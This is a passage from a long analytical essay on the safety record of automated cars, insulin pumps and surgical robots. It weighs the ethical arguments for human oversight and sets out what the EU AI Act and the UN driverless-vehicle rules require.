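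Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million non-freeway miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but that distance is too short for a clean record to prove much. The human drivers in the study, also off freeways, had about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over 50 million miles.

Waymo's total passed 250 million miles in the spring of 2026. In August, a man in Dallas died after another driver's car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). One death in N miles raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N. The distance needed for that bound to match the human rate rises to roughly 395 million miles with one death and 525 million with two.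 Excluding the Dallas death because another driver hit the man first would require excluding every blameless driver in a fatal crash from the human benchmark too, and ordinary crash counts don't separate them.

Waymo said that its data through December 2025 covered too few miles to test for a difference in deaths. It offered a simulation instead, in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The fall in serious injuries also makes a fall in deaths likely, assuming that serious crashes turn fatal about as often for automated cars as for human drivers. That assumption is plausible but uncertain, because the mix of crashes is so different.

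Software updates are also a problem because the calculation treats λ as fixed. Waymo pools its miles across all software versions, since splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyze. Its total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, the whole fleet would have to run one unchanged version for 15 months for that version to accumulate 250 million miles.

Pooling results across versions is reasonable if each version is at least as good as the one before. Overall crash rates give no sign that safety has declined, but freeways show how that assumption can fail in one setting. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in May 2026 and issued the construction-zone recall in June. In November, three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone on U.S. Route 101. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports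 that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company from the state's freeways, noting that the new incidents came after the corrections. The 82% figure excludes freeways, so no one could have seen this problem in it.

### A collision outside a school

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car waiting in a queue and ran into the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, braked but still hit her. She walked to the curb with minor injuries.

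Waymo's own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), adds that the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so that collision would have carried more than five times the energy.

The comparison covers only what happened after the girl appeared. It assumes a human driver would have been in the same place at the same speed, but a careful person who saw children being dropped off might already have slowed down. Driving a few miles per hour slower could have prevented the collision. Hard braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 253, from 289 to 36. A car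 that began braking at the same point at 15 mph, where the square is 225, would have stopped before reaching her. The limit was 15 mph in the stretch of school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the speeds are rounded and a slower car would have reached the spot a moment later. But it shows why choosing a safe speed matters at least as much as braking quickly. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed the caution expected near a school.

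The girl is presumably one of the six injured pedestrians in the table above, where human drivers would have injured 81. I think most people would accept that as good evidence that the cars protect pedestrians overall. But it doesn't show whether the cars drive too fast past schools, because the published categories don't separate children from adults or school hours from the rest of the day. That worry is plausible, since Waymo had recalled about 3,000 cars the month before because some had passed stopped school buses.

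### Trials of insulin systems and surgical robots

A randomized trial avoids most of the problems with benchmarks, because chance decides who gets the device and the two groups should otherwise be alike. Brown and colleagues reported one such trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They assigned 112 people with type 1 diabetes to a Tandem pump that adjusted insulin automatically, and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor without this feature. Over six months, the automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

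The evidence on rare harms was much weaker. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, and one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis. But 112 people for half a year amounts to 56 years of use. By the same rule of three, seeing no severe episodes in that time is compatible with a true rate as high as about five per 100 users per year.

A 13-week trial of the iLet, published by the Bionic Pancreas Research Group in the same journal in 2022, also had this problem. Average glucose control clearly improved. Severe lows were more frequent with the iLet, at 17.7 per 100 person-years compared with 10.8 under usual care, but chance could easily produce this difference because the rates correspond to about ten events among 219 people and three among 107.

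So these trials are good at measuring a benefit that most users get every day but very poor at finding faults that affect only a few users. A software defect that injures one user in 5,000 each year would have had about a 1% chance of showing up in the 2019 trial. The false blockage alarms on the Tandem Mobi were discovered only after the pump was on sale.

Autonomous surgery is at a much earlier stage. In July 2025 Kim and colleagues, a group centered at Johns Hopkins University, described in *Science Robotics* a robot that performed part of a gallbladder removal with no one at the controls. One neural network processed the camera images and produced short instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when something had gone wrong, and a second turned each instruction into movements of the instruments. The robot had to clip and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder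 to the body, a sequence of 17 tasks, and it succeeded on all eight gallbladders.

The trials used pig organs on a bench, which didn't bleed or move with breathing, and a mistake could not hurt anyone. Eight successes out of eight are also too few to rule out a high failure rate. If the true rate were 31%, a run of eight successes would still happen about one time in twenty. The experiment shows that a learned system can complete a long surgical sequence and recover from its own small errors, which is impressive, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the system would injure a patient.

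### Why injury reports can't give rates or causes

Once a medical device is in use, the public record consists mainly of adverse-event reports to the FDA. Reuters examined such reports on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). The system doesn't move the instruments, but a surgeon who can't see the tip of a tool may have little to check the displayed position against.

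In the roughly three years TruDi was on sale before its maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two of them had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury.

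The FDA's reports don't come with a count of operations, so the jump in TruDi reports, from fewer than three a year to about 25, can't show whether the risk per operation rose. If surgeons also used it nine times as often, that risk may not have changed. Crash counts have the same limitation. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the Los Angeles Times divided them by miles driven and found that the crash rate was falling. Reporting habits also distort the count. Publicity and lawsuits may bring in more reports, and some incidents are reported more than once and others not at all.

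Causes are just as hard to establish. An artery injury can happen in sinus surgery with any navigation system or none, and an injury report doesn't show what would have happened with the older software. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, so the cause could be the device, the way he used it, or bad luck. Even the basic facts may be in dispute. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms, but Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one.

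None of this shows that TruDi is safe. The reports justify an investigation, and the manufacturer's reply that nobody has proved a connection offers little reassurance, because the reporting system could hardly prove one. It would help to count the operations done with the old and new software and to have experts review the logs from each injury.

Recalls are a somewhat better signal, because someone has identified a fault. Tuoi Tre News also describes a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, in which researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorization, about twice the figure for all devices that the FDA cleared under similar rules. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of AI devices, and it may be inflated because the field is young. The number of authorized AI devices has doubled since 2022, and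 a device that has been on sale for 18 months can't have had a recall in its fifth year. Still, early recalls are what one would expect if devices reach patients with too little testing, and the FDA doesn't require patient trials for most AI devices.

### Safer on average

Many people think evidence like Waymo's settles the ethical question. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles means some 38,000 deaths. If automated cars that were only 10% safer could drive a tenth of those miles, each year of delay would mean about 380 more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that deploying a marginally safer system now prevents more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less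 often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while tolerating a terrible human record. He wants them judged on data from millions of miles rather than "a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive quotes him.

The main objection is that a new system can kill people who would otherwise have lived, even if it reduces the total number of deaths. Suppose that human drivers would have killed 100 people in a city and automated cars kill 50. Some of those 50 would have died anyway, but others would have lived. Their families can truthfully say that they lost someone because of the cars, while the people the cars saved will never know that they were saved.

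If this objection were always decisive, it would also rule out vaccination. Vaccines are acceptable because, before anyone knows who will be harmed, they lower the risk for nearly everyone. The objection is much stronger when one group can expect to lose so that others gain.

On current evidence, Waymo passes this test for the broad groups it measures. Injury crashes are down overall and for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, although people in rear-end crashes gain less. But the test can miss harm to groups that aren't measured. A crew repairing a freeway at night doesn't benefit from safer intersections while it works, and in 2026 it faced a new hazard from taxis that drove through the closure. Nobody was hurt in the November incidents on Route 101, but the average would have looked excellent even if someone had been.

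Deployment happens road by road and version by version, though arguments for deploying quickly tend to treat it as a single decision. California's DMV kept Waymo's taxis running on city streets, where their record is strong, but barred them from freeways until the company can show that they handle construction zones. The restriction may prevent the cars from saving lives on freeways in the meantime, but nobody can yet estimate how many because they have driven too few miles there.

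## What are the arguments for requiring human oversight, and do they hold?

California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways without asking the company to put a person back in each car. Many AI policies do require human oversight, meaning that someone is assigned to monitor a system and intervene to reduce harm. People who call for oversight often don't explain its purpose. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 publications on human control of AI in health and found no stated purpose in 124 of the 168 passages it analyzed.

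*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces human oversight partly to aviation, where the person's job is to prevent accidents, and partly to the debate over autonomous weapons, where it is to authorize a grave act. These jobs are different, since a surgeon who approves a robot's cutting plan has authorized the cut even if she would never notice the tool drifting by a millimeter.

### Four arguments

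The most common argument for human oversight is that people catch errors that machines miss. It assumes that machines make some dangerous mistakes a person would recognize, that a person assigned to watch will notice enough of them in time, and that their correct interventions will prevent more harm than their wrong ones cause. If all three are true, the system is safer with the person than without. Defenders usually have unusual cases in mind, such as a closed freeway ramp that a taxi's software doesn't recognize as closed.

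Another argument for human oversight is that a person must be able to answer for what a machine does. When a machine injures someone, somebody who could have prevented it owes the victim an explanation, and perhaps compensation, and a machine can't owe anything. But that person need not have been supervising the machine at the time. The engineers who built a one-second delay into Uber's braking could also answer for what the car did. The argument supports supervision only if nobody but a supervisor is close enough to the event to answer for it, which is often untrue. A supervisor may also have had no real say in what happened. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. The experiment measured how people felt, not whether they were responsible,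 but their feelings seem reasonable.

The third argument is that some decisions about a person's life or body are so grave that only a person may make them, even if a machine would decide more accurately. On this view, cutting into a patient is such a decision. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take this position on surgical robots, which they think should only support a human who makes the final decision. A gynecologist interviewed for *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* likewise said that a robot should never make critical clinical decisions without a physician's approval.

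It is hard to say which decision a person must make. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes an English program that used software to predict which older people were likely to fall. Staff disagreed about whether "the decision" was what care to offer someone or whose name to pass to the call center. The same problem arises in surgery when the surgeon decides to operate and approves the plan, but the robot adjusts the cutter's path as it cuts. A person has arguably made the decision that matters, although the robot made hundreds of smaller ones.

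The last argument is about consent. Patients and road users accept certain risks on the understanding that a human will exercise judgment. A company that removes the human changes those terms, so it must either keep a person in the role or ask for consent again. Hille and colleagues quote the view that surgical patients may need to know what power the surgeon has to override an autonomous robot, especially early on, before there are reliable statistics on its behavior.

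The premise is weaker on the road, because nobody asked pedestrians whether they accepted human drivers. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that the public resents risks that driving doesn't require, citing strong support for drunk-driving laws. If they are right, people have put up with human drivers because there was no safer way to travel by car, and a safer machine would suit them better.

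The arguments apply unevenly to the three machines:

| Argument | Insulin pump | Surgical robot | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| People catch errors | While the wearer is awake | If the surgeon can see the tool and finish by hand | Rarely in an emergency, more often when a car is stuck |
| Someone must answer | Mainly the manufacturer, since the wearer is the likely victim | Surgeon, hospital and manufacturer | The company, since nobody aboard is driving |
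| A person should decide | Weak, since wearers may delegate the care of their own bodies | Strong for whether and where to cut | Disputed, since a taxi endangers people without selecting anyone to harm |
| People consented to human judgment | No, the wearer chose automation | Yes, unless the patient agreed to something else | Riders chose automation, and nobody asked pedestrians |

### Meaningful human control

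These arguments are weak if the human's role is only nominal. Campaigners against autonomous weapons therefore demanded "meaningful human control", but they did not agree on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed a definition based on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a severe phobia doesn't respond to reasons in the right way, and a victim of brainwashing acts from a mechanism that isn't really theirs. The paper treats the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

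Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The condition also covers what the system would do if the facts were different, so a good record isn't enough to meet it. For example, an image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photos had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

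The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink.

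Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing could fail in the same way for a driver-assistance system if its engineers know what it can't detect and rely on the driver, while the driver thinks it detects everything. The car would then not be under meaningful human control, even with a person at the wheel for the whole trip.

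A driverless taxi, however, could meet both conditions. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch road authority, Santoni de Sio (2016) explains that meaningful control need not be direct, as long as the vehicle, roads and institutions together respond to people's reasons. He expected this to be very difficult to achieve for fully automated cars.

Waymo's taxis seem to satisfy the tracking condition on ordinary city streets, where they injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. They didn't satisfy it in the San Francisco blackout. A car that stops at a dark traffic signal responds to the danger of the intersection, but if it stays there for minutes, it isn't responding to the ambulance behind it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how often a system must respond correctly. They allow designers to meet the condition by simplifying the surroundings, for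 instance with separate lanes for automated vehicles. Keeping the taxis off freeways has a similar effect.

Tracing requires someone at Waymo who understood how the software handled construction zones and accepted that they would have to answer for any injury to a worker. The company knew of the problem by its June recall, and its taxis still entered a closed zone in November. If whoever approved freeway driving understood what the correction could and couldn't do, the condition is met, even though the decision turned out badly. If the engineers had doubts that never reached that person, it probably isn't met. Outsiders can't tell which happened.

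The Tandem Mobi insulin pump normally tracks well, because the wearer wants a safe glucose level and the dose changes as glucose changes. But the defect that shut pumps down over a false motor fault resembles the husky in the snow. The software responded to an electrical reading rather than to whether the pump could still deliver insulin, which is what mattered to the wearer. Tracing is easier here, because the engineers who wrote the shutdown rule were in a position to know that stopping insulin is dangerous and that wearers would blame the company for it. The wearer couldn't have known how the software checked the motor.

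The definition is weak because the word "reasons" is ambiguous. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve this ambiguity, which *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* explains. A motivating reason is a mental state, such as a passenger's wish to arrive on time. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, such as a child standing in the road. Responsibility seems to depend on normative reasons, but these are the same for everyone. A car that brakes for the child is responding to a reason that the programmer, the passenger and the regulator all share, so we need tracing, rather than tracking, to determine which of them is responsible.

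Meaningful control also doesn't make a system good. A company that knowingly programmed its taxis to protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians could satisfy both conditions.

### What an overseer needs

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether anyone along the chain is in control. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a particular overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They propose four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet:

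- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. It need not be perfect.
- Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles.
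- Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

The surgeon supervising a bone-milling robot can plausibly meet all four conditions. A sleeping pump wearer meets only one, having the right intentions, until an alarm wakes her, and even then she may not know whether the alarm is genuine. A passenger in an automated taxi knows little about what the software is about to do and has no driving controls.

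According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This connects the argument from answerability to the argument from errors, because an overseer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent an injury also can't fairly answer for it. A company therefore can't justify using a powerless supervisor by saying that at least someone is responsible.

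Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave their conditions vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions program need different kinds of oversight. They also show that well-meant measures can backfire. Overseers who must file a report each time they override the system may not override it when they should. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't prevent ill will, but they can make the job satisfying enough that people want to do it well.

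### Green's critique

The policy scholar Ben Green is the best-known critic of oversight rules. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can satisfy a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve the output without examining it. Discretion doesn't help much because, he finds, people tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Meaningful input is supposed to come from an overseer who understands the algorithm and doesn't depend on it, but explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

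Green's more serious charge is that the rules make bad systems acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm's accuracy by pointing to the person who checks it, then blame that person when the check fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The vendors blamed the people using the system, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks an algorithm that needs so many corrections should be improved or abandoned.

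His evidence comes mostly from courts, police and welfare agencies, and not all of it applies to machines. A judge may never learn whether releasing a defendant was the right decision, whereas a surgeon can often see that a cutter has left its planned path. But drivers and surgeons usually have much less time to decide than judges, and experiments on supervisors give further reason to doubt that human oversight works. His charge about legitimacy applies easily to machines. Because a driver is supposed to be watching, a carmaker can sell a system that misses some hazards and then blame the driver after a crash. The driver's position is sometimes called a moral crumple zone.

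### When the machine is the better driver

Designers often automate a task to remove human error, then put a person back in to supervise, as *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* observes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that human mistakes can then compound the machine's. To the error rate e and the catch rate d from the earlier example of medical advice, this adds f, the chance that the overseer turns a harmless action into a harmful one. If all harms are equally bad, oversight makes the system safer only when

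e × d > (1 − e) × f.

If a machine errs once in 100 actions and its overseer catches half the errors, oversight helps as long as the overseer spoils fewer than about one in 200 of the harmless actions. If the machine errs once in 10,000 actions, that limit falls to about one in 20,000. An overseer who helps today could therefore do net harm after a few years of software updates that make the machine more reliable, even if the overseer performs as well as before.

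Sparrow and Howard go further and argue that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars endanger others less than human drivers do. They reason that people have at most a weak right to impose risks on others who haven't agreed to them, and that anyone who still drives at that point adds an avoidable risk. They call such a driver "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) also questions whether some ordinary driving would remain permissible once safer automated cars are on sale at a similar price. Waymo's record suggests that its cars already meet Sparrow and Howard's safety condition for injury crashes on the city streets it serves.

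Sparrow and Howard think the period before full automation is dangerous too. The supervisor of a car that is 99.9% reliable will soon stop paying attention, and may need from two to more than thirty seconds to understand the situation again. They therefore think it is safer to sell cars that need no supervision, and that it is unethical to sell even those until they are at least as safe as human drivers.

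Their argument about driving compares a machine with a person, but to judge oversight we need to compare the machine alone with the machine and a person together. A person who drives worse than the machine can still improve its driving if the two make different mistakes. For example, almost any driver could have alerted Waymo's taxis to a closed ramp. The overseer's powers also matter, because someone who can only ask the car to stop safely has fewer ways to cause a crash than someone who can grab the wheel.

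In surgery, there is not yet a good case that keeping the surgeon in charge endangers patients. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025) cites commentators who find little robust evidence that even surgeon-controlled robots do better than conventional operations. Automated insulin delivery is closer to driving, since the trials found better glucose control with automation, and a wearer who constantly overrode the algorithm would probably lose some of that benefit.

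### Overseeing the whole service

Defenders of oversight accept much of this. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed, but they point to cases where operators caught a machine's errors, and to methods that could help. Training can expose overseers to deliberate faults so they learn to recognize them. In another method, the program gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains one answer, the program proceeds alone. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. This could suit a diagnosis or a surgical plan, but emergency braking leaves no time for a person to choose.

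Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of oversight to the risk. A person would approve or correct individual outputs where the risk is high, and monitor the system where it is low. This makes sense for clinical software, but an automated taxi would need approval in situations where it has only a second or two to react. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review can cause harmful delays in emergencies. The form of oversight has to depend on the time available as well as the risk.

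Their scheme also includes people in command of a system's overall objectives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a similar role "over the loop", in which people set the goals and review overall performance instead of individual actions. Traffic lights work roughly this way. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* points out that most societies accept them without wanting a human signaler back, but would almost certainly want someone watching the anesthetic during an operation.

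A robotaxi company would oversee its service by tracking crash rates, restricting where the cars drive, and suspending the fleet when a fault appears. One team can do this for thousands of cars, and nobody has to react within a second. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that such aggregate review detects harm to individuals late. In Phoenix, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes, so even a quick team could have prevented only the second collision. The paper therefore recommends combining aggregate review of the whole system with live monitoring, and adding individual approval where the stakes are high or the people affected are vulnerable.

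Green's own remedy is similar. He uses "human oversight" to mean only judgment at the moment of a particular decision, and he wants to rely more on institutional checks. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and win public approval. He would rely mainly on the algorithm where it is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion, a description that fits overnight insulin dosing. He would leave the decision to people where the task needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. California's freeway restriction takes a similar approach by putting the burden of proof on Waymo.

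### Which arguments depend on facts?

The argument that people catch errors is entirely empirical. It fails for a particular system if tests show that the system's overseers miss too many errors or interfere too often.

The argument that someone must answer for a death is only partly factual, since no experiment could show that nobody needs to. But whether a particular overseer had enough power and knowledge to answer for it is a question of fact, and if she didn't, responsibility must lie with the designers and managers. Oversight of the whole service often provides answerability better than a supervisor does, because it involves the people who chose to deploy the system.

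The question of consent is also partly empirical and partly ethical. Surveys could show what patients and pedestrians believed they were accepting, and what they would accept if asked, but not whether a company needs permission to expose people to a new kind of risk when doing so lowers the total risk.

The principle that a person should decide doesn't rest on safety data, so a better safety record can't refute it, and oversight of the whole service doesn't satisfy it. But insisting on it may lead to more deaths, and data can be used to measure how many. Suppose five in every 10,000 patients someday died when a surgical robot worked alone, and eight died when a surgeon had to approve each cut. Anyone who required approval would be accepting three more deaths per 10,000 operations for the sake of the principle. Some patients might choose that risk for themselves, which would be easier to defend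 than a rule that imposed it on everyone.

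## What does the law require of human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. From 2 August 2028, this duty will apply directly to AI in medical devices, but it won't apply directly to AI in cars. International rules for automated driving, adopted in June 2026, let a car operate with nobody on board who could take over if its manufacturer can show that it drives safely. US law has no general requirement for human oversight of medical devices, so the FDA considers the person's role device by device.

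### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider, and an organization that uses it, such as a hospital, its deployer. The current wording of Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, sets out the oversight duty in five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a person on the loop can be enough. The Article doesn't define "effectively" or set a minimum for d, the share of the machine's errors that the overseer catches. A provider could therefore claim to comply whether its overseers catch 90% of errors or 10%. Technical standards may eventually set a minimum, but European standards bodies are behind schedule.

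Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. Those requirements partly answer Green's complaint that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable, because a provider can't lawfully substitute an overseer for an accurate system.

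Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the machine, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a bone-milling robot, the provider might build in a pause pedal and tell the hospital to keep a trained surgeon at the table. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

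Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behavior.
- Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives advice and a person decides.
- Interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available for the purpose.
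- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities cover two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Understanding and interpretation provide epistemic access, and the ability to override or stop the system provides causal power. The Article gives much less attention to self-control. A surgeon can know about automation bias and still trust the robot too much at the end of a long shift. The Article doesn't address the remaining condition, the overseer's intentions.

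The powers to reverse and stop suit software better than machinery. Nobody can reverse an injection or a cut, so the overseer of a physical machine has to override it before it acts. The "safe state" requirement matters because an insulin pump that simply stops puts its wearer in danger. Paragraph 4 leaves the provider to determine what that state is.

Paragraph 5 covers only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. No comparable rule requires a second person to confirm a robot's surgical plan.

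### Medical devices, machinery and cars

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections, A and B. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, but only a handful of the Act's articles, not including Article 14, apply to products covered by Section B laws.

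The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both the dates and the lists. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The three kinds of product now stand as follows:

| | Medical devices | Machinery | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section of Annex I | A | B, moved from A in July 2026 | B |
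| Does Article 14 apply directly? | Yes | No | No |
| How its content can reach the product | Through the Act itself | The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules | The Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules |
| Timing | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | No deadline for new vehicle rules |

Machinery makers have been spared duplicate paperwork more than oversight, because the Commission must write requirements for them that reflect those for high-risk AI and give a consistent level of protection. The duty for vehicles is weaker. The Commission only has to take the requirements "into account", so it could consider Article 14 and decide that it doesn't suit a car with no driver. But according to a recital to the Omnibus, which explains the law without binding anyone, the vehicle rules are expected to incorporate corresponding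 requirements in due course. Lawmakers haven't explained what human oversight would mean for a taxi with no one inside.

Medical device makers wanted the same treatment as machinery but got what Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes as a partial compromise. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties because device law already provides equal or better protection. The oversight duty in Article 14 is among those it could limit. European device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error but has no direct counterpart to Article 14, so oversight is probably one of the harder duties to remove in this way.

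Even in medicine, Article 14 will not apply to many of the machines described so far. The Act covers AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A robot that mills bone along a programmed path and a pump that calculates doses from a fixed formula may therefore not be covered, though both act on the body without approval of each action. A robot that needs approval for every cut could be covered because it uses a neural network to plan the cuts.

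The Act's oversight requirements also suit hospitals better than homes. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity, such as someone wearing an insulin pump. The provider must still design a learned dosing system so that people can oversee it, but no organization has to assign a competent overseer. Oversight would naturally fall to the wearer, who is asleep for a third of the day.

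If a company sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model afterward without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A pump launched in July 2028 could stay on sale for years without complying with Article 14. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to put off major redesigns, including those that would make a device safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

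### The UN rules on automated driving

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic also requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats that requirement as met while the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the applicable technical rules and national law. The content of those technical rules is therefore very important, because complying with them can now take the place of having a human driver.

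On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. It adopted two similar texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognize one another's approvals, as European countries do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

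After a vote in Geneva, each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the Global Technical Regulation, and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The vote alone therefore doesn't make the regulation binding in the United States. China's delegate told the drafting group that her country was preparing more detailed national rules based on the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

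Both texts place most of the duties on the manufacturer. It must have a safety management system, meaning an organized way of finding hazards, deciding who may approve a release and learning from incidents. It must test the automated driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety problems to the authorities.

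In-service monitoring can reveal problems that the evidence before approval didn't show. Under such rules, incidents like Waymo's at closed freeway ramps should lead the company to revise its safety case, and an authority can restrict the vehicles if it isn't satisfied.

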